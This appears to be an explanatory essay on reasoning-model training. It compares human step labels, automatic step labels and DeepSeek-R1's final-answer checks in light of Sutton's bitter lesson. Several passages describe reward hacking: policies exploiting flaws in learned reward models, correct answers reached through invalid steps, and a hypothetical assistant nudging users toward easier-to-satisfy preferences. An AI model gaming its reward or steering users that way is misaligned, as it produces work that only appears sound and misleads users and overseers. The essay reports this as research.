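# Does the success of outcome rewards in reasoning models confirm the bitter lesson?

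## Step rewards, outcome rewards and Sutton's bitter lesson

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have disagreed about what to score. In 2023 a leading method relied on people who marked every step of a solution as right or wrong. Two years later the best openly documented models, including DeepSeek-R1, learned mainly from an automatic check of the final answer. Some see this as another instance of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Others think the newer approach succeeded because answers in mathematics and code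 are easy to check, which is not true of a lot of other work.

### One problem, two rewards

For the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label solutions to problems like this one. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a model answers as follows.

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
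2. The fraction equals 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Multiplying out, 5x = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.
5. The numerator is 7.

Step 3 is wrong. It should give 6x − 14, which leads to the right answer, 14.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt. Here it is 0, and the model would have received the same 0 for writing nonsense from the first line. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so steps 1 and 2 pass and step 3 fails. Step 4 follows correctly from a false line, so how to label it is a matter of convention. In an earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators for the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair, since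 step labels then add only the location of the first error.

Outcome rewards can also give full marks to a solution with faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the model, solving a problem about face masks, asserts that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the correct total of 12. Among problems answered correctly, their model trained only on final answers made at least one bad step 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for a model that imitated human-written solutions. The two models got nearly the same share of answers right. The raters who judged the steps often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

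In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns probabilities to what comes next. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. A checker is a program that automatically tests whether a result is correct. For the fraction problem, it only has to compare the answer with 14.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts and three of them reach 14. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which converts such rewards into advantages, meaning how much better each attempt did than the average of its group:

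advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With three 1s and five 0s, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets roughly +1.3 and each wrong one roughly −0.8. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct rollouts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Steps 1 and 2 of the faulty solution were fine, but they get the same −0.8 as step 3.

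Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment. Outcome rewards do this through comparison across many attempts. The sound opening also appears in correct rollouts and is reinforced there, while the slip in step 3 appears almost only in wrong ones. This takes a lot of compute, and it fails when no rollout succeeds, because all the rewards are then equal. Lightman and colleagues note that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed provides little information.

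A policy can also score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained on user satisfaction that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

A second trained model often supplies the score. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an attempt, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores the finished attempt. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that cuts a rollout into consecutive pieces and gives each one a number. An ORM is the trivial case with a single piece. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, Lightman and colleagues multiplied its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. If a PRM gave the five steps above 0.99, 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.03.

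The labels used in training do not fully determine what a reward model learns. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on whether final answers were correct. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels 77% of the time. They suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

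Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker, rather than a trained scorer, to supply the outcome reward. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLVR as the major new stage that developers added to model training that year. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy checker is hard to fool but gives a sparse signal, while a process reward model (PRM) gives denser feedback but is a learned approximation, with biases that a policy can exploit during training.

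### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling price of computation. Because research projects are short, researchers tend to treat the computation available to them as fixed, and the obvious way to get better results is then to build in what people know about the problem. Sutton sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Later the gains level off, and the approach even holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

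The methods that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

Go repeated the pattern 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once they applied search effectively at scale. Self-play also mattered because it let programs learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, by playing against themselves.

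Sutton's thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he does not call human knowledge useless. He grants that using it and exploiting computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they do in practice. He would expect a method built on human step labels to do well at an early stage, so the fact that one led the field in 2023 is not a counterexample. The essay is also vague about when such methods should plateau, which makes it hard to refute with any single result.

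The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a "soft" interpretation, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Sutton's essay supports the soft one. He does not claim that any system improves if it is made big enough. The same post points out that Sutton writes about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves open what to make of training data that people produce by hand. It is therefore arguable whether hundreds of thousands of human step labels are built-in knowledge or data for a general learning method.

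In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton takes no position on whether to reward steps or results. The value function in his Go example scores intermediate positions, long before the game ends. He objects to people building their own ideas of good thinking into the machine, so a step-level signal that a program learns for itself from wins and losses is consistent with his argument.

### What is judged, and who judges

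Whether a training signal is based on the steps or the result is a separate question from who or what judges them. Each combination exists in some form.

| | People | A program | A trained model | Further rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | Labellers mark each line as right or wrong | A script compares intermediate numbers with a reference solution | A PRM, or a model judge that reads step by step | The policy finishes the solution many times from this step; the share of correct endings is the step's score |
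| **Result** | Readers pick the better of two finished texts | An answer matcher or a test suite | An ORM, or a model judge that grades the finished work | The commonest answer among many rollouts serves as the answer key |

People can judge results as well as steps. The most common kind of reward model is based on readers' choices between finished texts, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Programs can also judge steps to some extent. Uesato and colleagues tried an existing heuristic that labels steps by matching intermediate calculations, and got 15.9% wrong final answers, compared with 14.1% using human step labels. Judging steps by further rollouts appeals to researchers because collecting human labels for every step does not scale, as *Rewarding Progress* explains. The paper proposes rewarding a step for the progress it makes towards a correct solution,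 which requires no human judgment of the step itself.

The columns overlap. A PRM trained on human labels belongs under "trained model" if we classify by what produces the score during training, and under "people" if we classify by where the standard came from. Yang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an answer key, through which people influence each task separately, and a reward model, which turns human judgements into an evaluator that developers can reuse.

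The shift from human step labels to answer checking moved diagonally across this table, from people judging steps to a program judging results. "Outcome rewards beat process rewards" and "automatic checking beat human labelling" therefore describe the same historical event, which cannot by itself show which change mattered. How the reward was used also changed. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions; they used their reward models to pick the best of many finished attempts. A signal that is good for choosing among solutions may still be a poor one to train against, because training can lead the policy to exploit the signal's flaws.

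Cleaner comparisons change either the judge or the thing judged, but not both. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used one large PRM to label both the steps and the whole solutions in the same set, so only the thing judged varied. They also labelled the whole solutions by checking the final answer. Comparing those labels with the PRM's whole-solution labels varies only the judge. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) keeps the model and the training algorithm constant and compares process rewards, outcome rewards and three weighted mixtures of the two.

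### The general-methods reading and the checker reading

On the general-methods reading, the move to outcome rewards confirms the bitter lesson. Human step labels helped developers get more out of each attempt when attempts were expensive. As computation got cheaper, developers could sample many more rollouts and assign credit statistically, without deciding in advance what good reasoning looks like. *o1 a technical primer*, written after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, places that model in a trend in which "increasingly inexpensive compute displaces constantly expensive human input". The primer draws this conclusion but leaves open whether OpenAI had used process rewards. The most defensible form of the reading is therefore about where the reward signal comes from, and it is compatible with step rewards produced by computation.

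On the checker reading, the move to outcome rewards depended on checkers that were easy to run, and step-level signals will return where such checkers are missing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is for AI to learn. He lists the properties that help: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, checking many solutions at once, little noise, and a way to rank solutions by quality. The fraction problem has nearly all of these. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, similarly argues that a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Where it can't, he expects progress to depend on generalisation from other tasks or on weaker means such as imitation.

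Neither Wei nor Karpathy concludes that step rewards will come back. That conclusion also requires steps to be easier to judge than results when no checker exists. Uesato and colleagues came close to this premise in 2022, when they suggested, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success is available and process feedback otherwise. In the same year Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant, argued for process supervision on tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes arrive too late or not at all. They proposed breaking long tasks into short pieces that people can judge one by one. They also conceded, well before DeepSeek-R1, that "the history of machine learning is the bitter lesson of outcomes winning".

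The further premise is open to doubt. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and for such a task, judging each piece takes more work than judging the whole.

The readings barely differ on school mathematics, but they differ more on harder material, and mathematical proofs are the nearest example. A proof can reach the correct final answer and still be invalid, so the argument itself has to be judged. On the general-methods reading, one verdict on the whole proof and a great many attempts should be enough, and human grading of individual steps should fade away. On the checker reading, outcome rewards should work well for proofs in a formal language, which a program can verify, but step-by-step grading should come back for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

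Open-ended writing has no answer key. McLaughlin recalls wondering in high school how to train a system to write philosophy essays. He thought that rewarding it with a teacher's grades would never make it better than the teacher, and he still knows of no better reward. Those who hold the checker reading expect training on a single overall score to stall here, or to end in reward hacking, unless someone divides the judgement into smaller parts. On the general-methods reading, hand-written criteria should help at first and then be replaced by judgements of quality that models learn at scale. A rubric, a written list of criteria for a judge, usually applies to the finished text, so it divides the judgement without judging any steps. If rubrics succeed, that would support the claim that checkers matter, but would be only weak evidence that step rewards will return.

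Credit assignment is hardest in long agent tasks, where a model takes many actions with tools or software before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Yang and colleagues treat a single question and answer as the special case with one action; with more actions, later results depend on earlier decisions. The general-methods reading predicts that success at the end of the task will remain the main signal, that more rollouts will make up for its sparseness, and that any step signals will come from computation. The checker reading predicts rewards for partial progress or single actions, at least where the final result is slow, resource-intensive or ambiguous. But some long tasks end in an easy check, such as running a programming agent's code against a test suite. If step rewards also help on those tasks, the cause cannot be a missing checker and is more likely the length of the task.

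## PRM800K and Math-Shepherd: step labels from people, then from computation

In the first systematic comparison of step labels and outcome labels, the two performed about equally well. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers that a program can check by matching text. Every solver started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human raters found at least one bad step.

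The solver with the least human guidance was given five worked examples. In each of five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and was trained to imitate the ones that reached the right answer. This method, called expert iteration, is a simple form of reinforcement learning. A second solver was trained to imitate full solutions written by people. The team also trained an ORM on whether final answers were correct, and a PRM on 9,856 step labels from annotators, covering 1,560 solutions.

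At test time, these reward models helped to choose among 96 finished solutions. In some runs, they also selected the solver's training data. With the ORM, the solver learned from the highest-scoring complete solution. With the PRM, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, learned from the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

| How the solver learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
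|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The human step labels made almost no difference to final-answer accuracy. The PRM was 0.7 points better than the ORM at choosing solutions, and 0.2 points worse when it also guided training. Answer checks also required far less human input, with one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a written solution.

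Reasoning errors varied much more. A solver trained only on answer checks made a bad step in 12.4% of its correct solutions, even when an ORM chose among its outputs. Training the same kind of solver on the ORM's scores instead reduced this to 5.5%. That ORM was also trained only on answer checks, so most of the improvement in reasoning came without human step labels. This fits the general-methods reading fairly well. But Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result.

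### 800,000 labels from people

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their solver was a version of GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a collection at the level of high-school competitions.

Labellers saw a problem, its correct answer and a solution from the model with one step per line. They rated a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made none, and negative otherwise. The researchers withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one route.

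At first, labellers rated several alternative steps at each point, and wrote their own if all of them were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. The researchers then switched to complete solutions and collected labels in ten rounds. In each round they ranked new solutions with their best PRM so far, sent labellers the highest-ranked ones that ended in a wrong answer, and retrained the PRM. If a wrong solution scores highly, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, so labelling that solution's steps is more useful than labelling an obvious mistake. In a smaller simulation, the researchers estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

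As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, yet labellers judged 73% of the steps to be correct. An outcome reward would have given 86% of these solutions a 0. Because the solutions were selected for failure, the figures are a poor guide to a typical batch, but they show that a single score for the final answer can hide many correct steps.

The labelling required skilled and expensive labour. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work like teaching assistance at slightly better pay. Candidates first had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. The project collected 1,085,590 labels and released them all as PRM800K. For training, the team discarded quality-control items and steps that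 labellers could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Lightman, one of the method's developers, acknowledged within two months of publication that the cost of human data rises linearly with the amount and that harder mathematics needs rarer experts. Sutton's objection to human knowledge is partly about these limits.

### Choosing among finished solutions

To test the PRM, the researchers had the solver write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out from training. Each solution's score was the product of the PRM's step probabilities, which slightly favours shorter solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, while thirty give about 0.55. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference.

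The solution with the highest score became the system's answer, and a program checked it. Lightman and colleagues report that selecting solutions with the PRM gave the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. The PRM's lead grew as the number of candidates increased.

Majority vote cannot help when the solver nearly always fails. The solver correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in only about one of every thousand attempts, but the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. Lightman and colleagues chose this example to show the PRM at its best, and they also included cases where it missed a subtle counting error. They then tested both reward models on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams that could not have been in the model's training data. Selecting solutions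 with the PRM gave correct answers to 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM.

The main comparison was confounded because the ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random rather than picked for difficulty. In the smaller simulation, where the large PRM replaced the human labellers, every reward model trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions came second, and answer checks came last. The PRM's advantage therefore came partly from a better judge, which did not reward answers that were right by luck, and partly from judging individual steps. Lightman suggested in his talk that much more data might close the second part of the gap. The team did not test this, but if he is right, the advantage of step labels would be efficiency,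 much as in the general-methods reading.

The simulation also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference between step and outcome labels. They had compared a small number of step labels with a large number of outcome labels, and in the simulation roughly those quantities performed about equally well.

In all these experiments the solver stayed the same, and the PRM only chose among its finished solutions. Lightman called it an open question how the labels could help train a model that writes better solutions.

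Choosing among solutions is a much gentler test of a reward model than training with it, because the PRM does not influence the candidates the solver writes, and they hit on its flaws only by chance. Lightman and colleagues never tried using their PRM to train the solver, so later failures of PRMs in training do not refute their 2023 result. Those failures include reward hacking, which is described in work that *VeriGate* cites and which DeepSeek gave as one reason for dropping PRMs.

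The same limit applies to the paper's claims about safety. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that it has a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performs better. Their experiments support the claim about performance, at least for choosing solutions. But the claim about safety is mostly about training a solver, and they did not yet have evidence for that.

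### Step scores from continuations

Seven months later, in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced step labels without human labellers. The team, which included researchers from DeepSeek, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to estimate how promising a position is.

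To label a step, a second model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to that point and finishes it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the answer key. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

soft label = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

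The correct answer to the fraction problem from the previous section is 14. The faulty solution correctly sets up 5x = 2(3x − 7) in step 2, but multiplies out wrongly to 5x = 6x − 7 in step 3 and concludes that the numerator is 7. Suppose the completer continues eight times from each point, with these results.

| Solution so far ends with | Continuations reaching 14 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
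|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| Step 3: 5x = 6x − 7 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | No |
| Step 5: the numerator is 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

Three continuations from step 3 can succeed even though the step is wrong, because the completer may derive x = 7, substitute it back, find that 7/14 is not 2/5, and redo the multiplication. The hard label does not distinguish a recoverable wrong step from a correct one. With a better completer, six of the eight continuations might recover, and the wrong step would then get a soft label of 0.75. A correct step on a very hard problem could easily score lower, because the soft label also depends on how difficult the rest of the problem is.

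More continuations can make the hard label worse. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of four continuations will succeed in about 34% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴), and at least one of eight in about 57%. The hard label can also mark a correct step as wrong. If the completer succeeds from a correct step 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in about 43% of cases.

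Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand, all from the easier GSM8K problems. With four continuations and a large completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. They still used hard labels from eight continuations for their main dataset of some 440,000 solutions, because these labels fitted a standard training setup and the resulting PRM did about as well as one based on soft labels.

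The resulting PRM was better at picking correct solutions to MATH problems than an ORM or majority vote. Given 256 candidates per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it picked a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for majority vote.

Wang and colleagues then trained solvers against the PRM, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward at the end of every step. Mistral-7B improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when an ORM gave one reward at the end. On GSM8K it improved from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with the ORM. So step rewards can work in training, at least for small models over a limited run. However, the comparison was with a learned ORM, not with a checker that rewards the final answer directly, which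 later became the dominant method.

In these results, the PRM lost its advantage over majority vote after the training. Before the training, it was better at choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems, with 37.3% correct against 35.1%. Afterwards it was worse, with 41.1% against 42.3%. The team suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved solver. A fixed PRM can fall behind the model it has helped to train, and updating it requires new labels, which are easier to produce by computation than with expert annotators.

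### What human labels still did better

On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better PRM than PRM800K did, but Wang and colleagues cautioned that their dataset was four times larger and that PRM800K's labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test. The result shows that a larger set of automatic labels can beat a smaller set of human ones, but not which kind would be better if the datasets were the same size.

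Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team made a more direct comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on different labels, then tested how well each PRM could pick the best of eight solutions and how well it could find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The second test is scored by F1, which is high only if a model does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

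| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Correct when picking from eight | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The four PRMs were nearly equal at picking solutions, and majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, though it had the least training data. Its lead was greatest on olympiad-level problems. In the hardest set, it located the first error in about 30% of the flawed solutions, compared with 4% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

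Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that people judge whether a step is correct, while continuations estimate how likely it is to lead to success. The continuation score is therefore a value function, like the one in Sutton's Go example. It may work well for a solver that only has to reach the right answer, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the argument is valid.

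Zhang and colleagues removed some of the noise without using human labels. They kept only the solutions on which the continuations and a model judge agreed about where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors much better than one trained on labels from continuations alone. It did only as well as a PRM trained on the model judge's labels, and worse than one trained on human labels. But by January 2025 the team had released PRMs, also trained on automatic labels filtered in this way, that found errors better than the other open models in its tests, including the one trained on PRM800K.

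### Where this leaves the two readings

PRM800K combined step rewards with paid human judgments of each step. Math-Shepherd kept the step rewards but generated the labels automatically. The bitter lesson favours this change, because human labels were expensive and grew only as fast as the budget for expert labour, while automatic ones grew with computation. *StepWiser* (2025) calls human annotation generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets, and *SCAN* (2025) treats continuations as a promising but noisy replacement. Step rewards themselves are compatible with the bitter lesson, since a step score based on many continuations is a product of search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommends.

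Math-Shepherd supports the checker reading less than it might seem to. As Yang and colleagues point out, the method removes the need for human marks on each step but still depends on the final answer. Without an answer key, it can't tell which continuations succeeded. It therefore produces step rewards mainly where an outcome reward is already available, and can't replace a missing checker. Human step labels don't require an answer key. Lightman noted that they could in principle extend to proofs, which have no final answer to match, though it would be harder to find people able to judge them.

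Automatic labelling also takes computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations to label, and a developer could use that computation for additional complete attempts with an ordinary outcome reward. Whether step labels are worthwhile depends on how well outcome rewards do with the same amount of computation, and Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

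Researchers kept building PRMs in the following years, mostly with automatic labels. More recently, they have built them for tasks such as answering questions from retrieved documents, as in *PRO-Step* (2026). Meanwhile, the developers of the best openly documented reasoning models turned to rewards for the final answer.

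## DeepSeek-R1: training on final answers alone

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing what the training rewarded. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes only large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for training and gave the model longer to think. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

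Outsiders tried to work out the rest. A newsletter post, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, compared the system to closed-loop control, in which a machine uses feedback to keep correcting itself. The technical primer on o1 quoted in the first section described four possibilities. OpenAI might have sampled many attempts and trained the model to imitate those that passed a check (the primer called this guess and check). It might have scored unfinished attempts with a PRM, or used such scores to guide a search, as Go programs do. Or it might have joined failed and successful attempts into one text, so that the model learned to notice mistakes and recover from them. The primer described o1 as replacing human input with less expensive computation, but its author suspected that guess and check would waste too much computation. The computer scientist Sasha Rush thought some form of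 process reward was the most likely explanation.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. The primer's author now concluded that guess and check might have been enough for o1, without PRMs or tree search. This was still a guess, because DeepSeek had shown only that another company could match OpenAI's results by simple means.

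Hunter Lightman, first author of the step-label study, also worked on o1. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, and that this had produced various "bespoke systems". A model trained with the o1 method beat all of them on mathematics tests. When it got stuck, it would also stop, write that something was wrong and try another route, which Lightman had not expected from a model that only predicts the next token. His remark doesn't make clear whether the PRM trained on PRM800K was among the systems that lost, or whether step rewards played a part in o1. His colleague Noam Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack. The model did so once the team let it think for longer, which Brown called a "clean,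 scalable approach".

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company trained this version further on programming problems and added strategies engineered for such contests. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, so the system wrote many candidate programs and picked 50 using tests and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI calculated that picking at random would have scored 156. When the company raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 points without any selection strategy, enough for a gold medal. As Sutton would expect, submitting many more programs worked better than selecting a few carefully, but only because the contest's grader could check whether each program worked.

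The same dependence on checking may explain where o1 was strong. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Brown's explanation was that many scientific and technical problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are relatively easy to check.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models: R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which also went through several other kinds of training. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The team skipped this step for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns limit what a model explores.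 They point out that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would need to learn.

Each training step began with 32 questions, and the policy generated 16 attempts at each. The prompt specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, but included no guidance on how to reason. A program then scored each attempt, comparing the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics and running the code against a set of tests in competition programming. Attempts that used the tags properly also received a format reward, weighted equally with the score for correctness. If all 16 attempts use the tags properly, this reward adds the same amount to each and does not change how they compare.

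DeepSeek used GRPO, whose formula appears in the first section. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

advantage of a correct attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − p) / p) and each wrong one gets −√(p / (1 − p)).

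| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A lone success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on the policy. A group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. A policy that solves a question once in ten attempts will produce such a group about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, as Lightman's solver did on the trigonometry problem in the previous section, about 98% of groups will contain no successes. A good PRM could still score better failures above worse ones.

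The advantages then determine how the model changes. Averaged over the group, training tries to increase this quantity:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

A is the advantage of an attempt. The ratio r is the attempt's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much at once. D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from its starting point over a long run.

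### Five million attempts

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, breaks down the model's progress on MATH by difficulty. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run.

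The model's attempts also became much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this change as a strategy that the model developed without instruction. However, they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so some of the late change in style may be due to the higher limit.

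The number of attempts shows why DeepSeek wanted an automatic reward. If people had marked ten steps in every attempt, a conservative figure when attempts could run to thousands of tokens, they would have had to provide about 53 million labels. That is about 67 times the 800,000 in PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. Even at an assumed ten cents a label, the work would have cost $5.3 million. The computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the far larger job of training the base model.

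The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had proposed labelling the steps of every attempt by hand. The actual alternative to DeepSeek's checker was a process reward model (PRM), which the team had tried.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In the *Nature* supplement, Guo and colleagues give three reasons against using a process reward model (PRM). First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, which does not divide neatly into lines as algebra does. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

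The team still found PRMs good at ranking finished attempts, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was small compared with the added computation. The team also cautions that its failures do not prove PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. It reports no measurements for these attempts, so it is hard to judge how good its PRMs were or how badly the policy exploited them. The account is useful because the team built a leading model, but it is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

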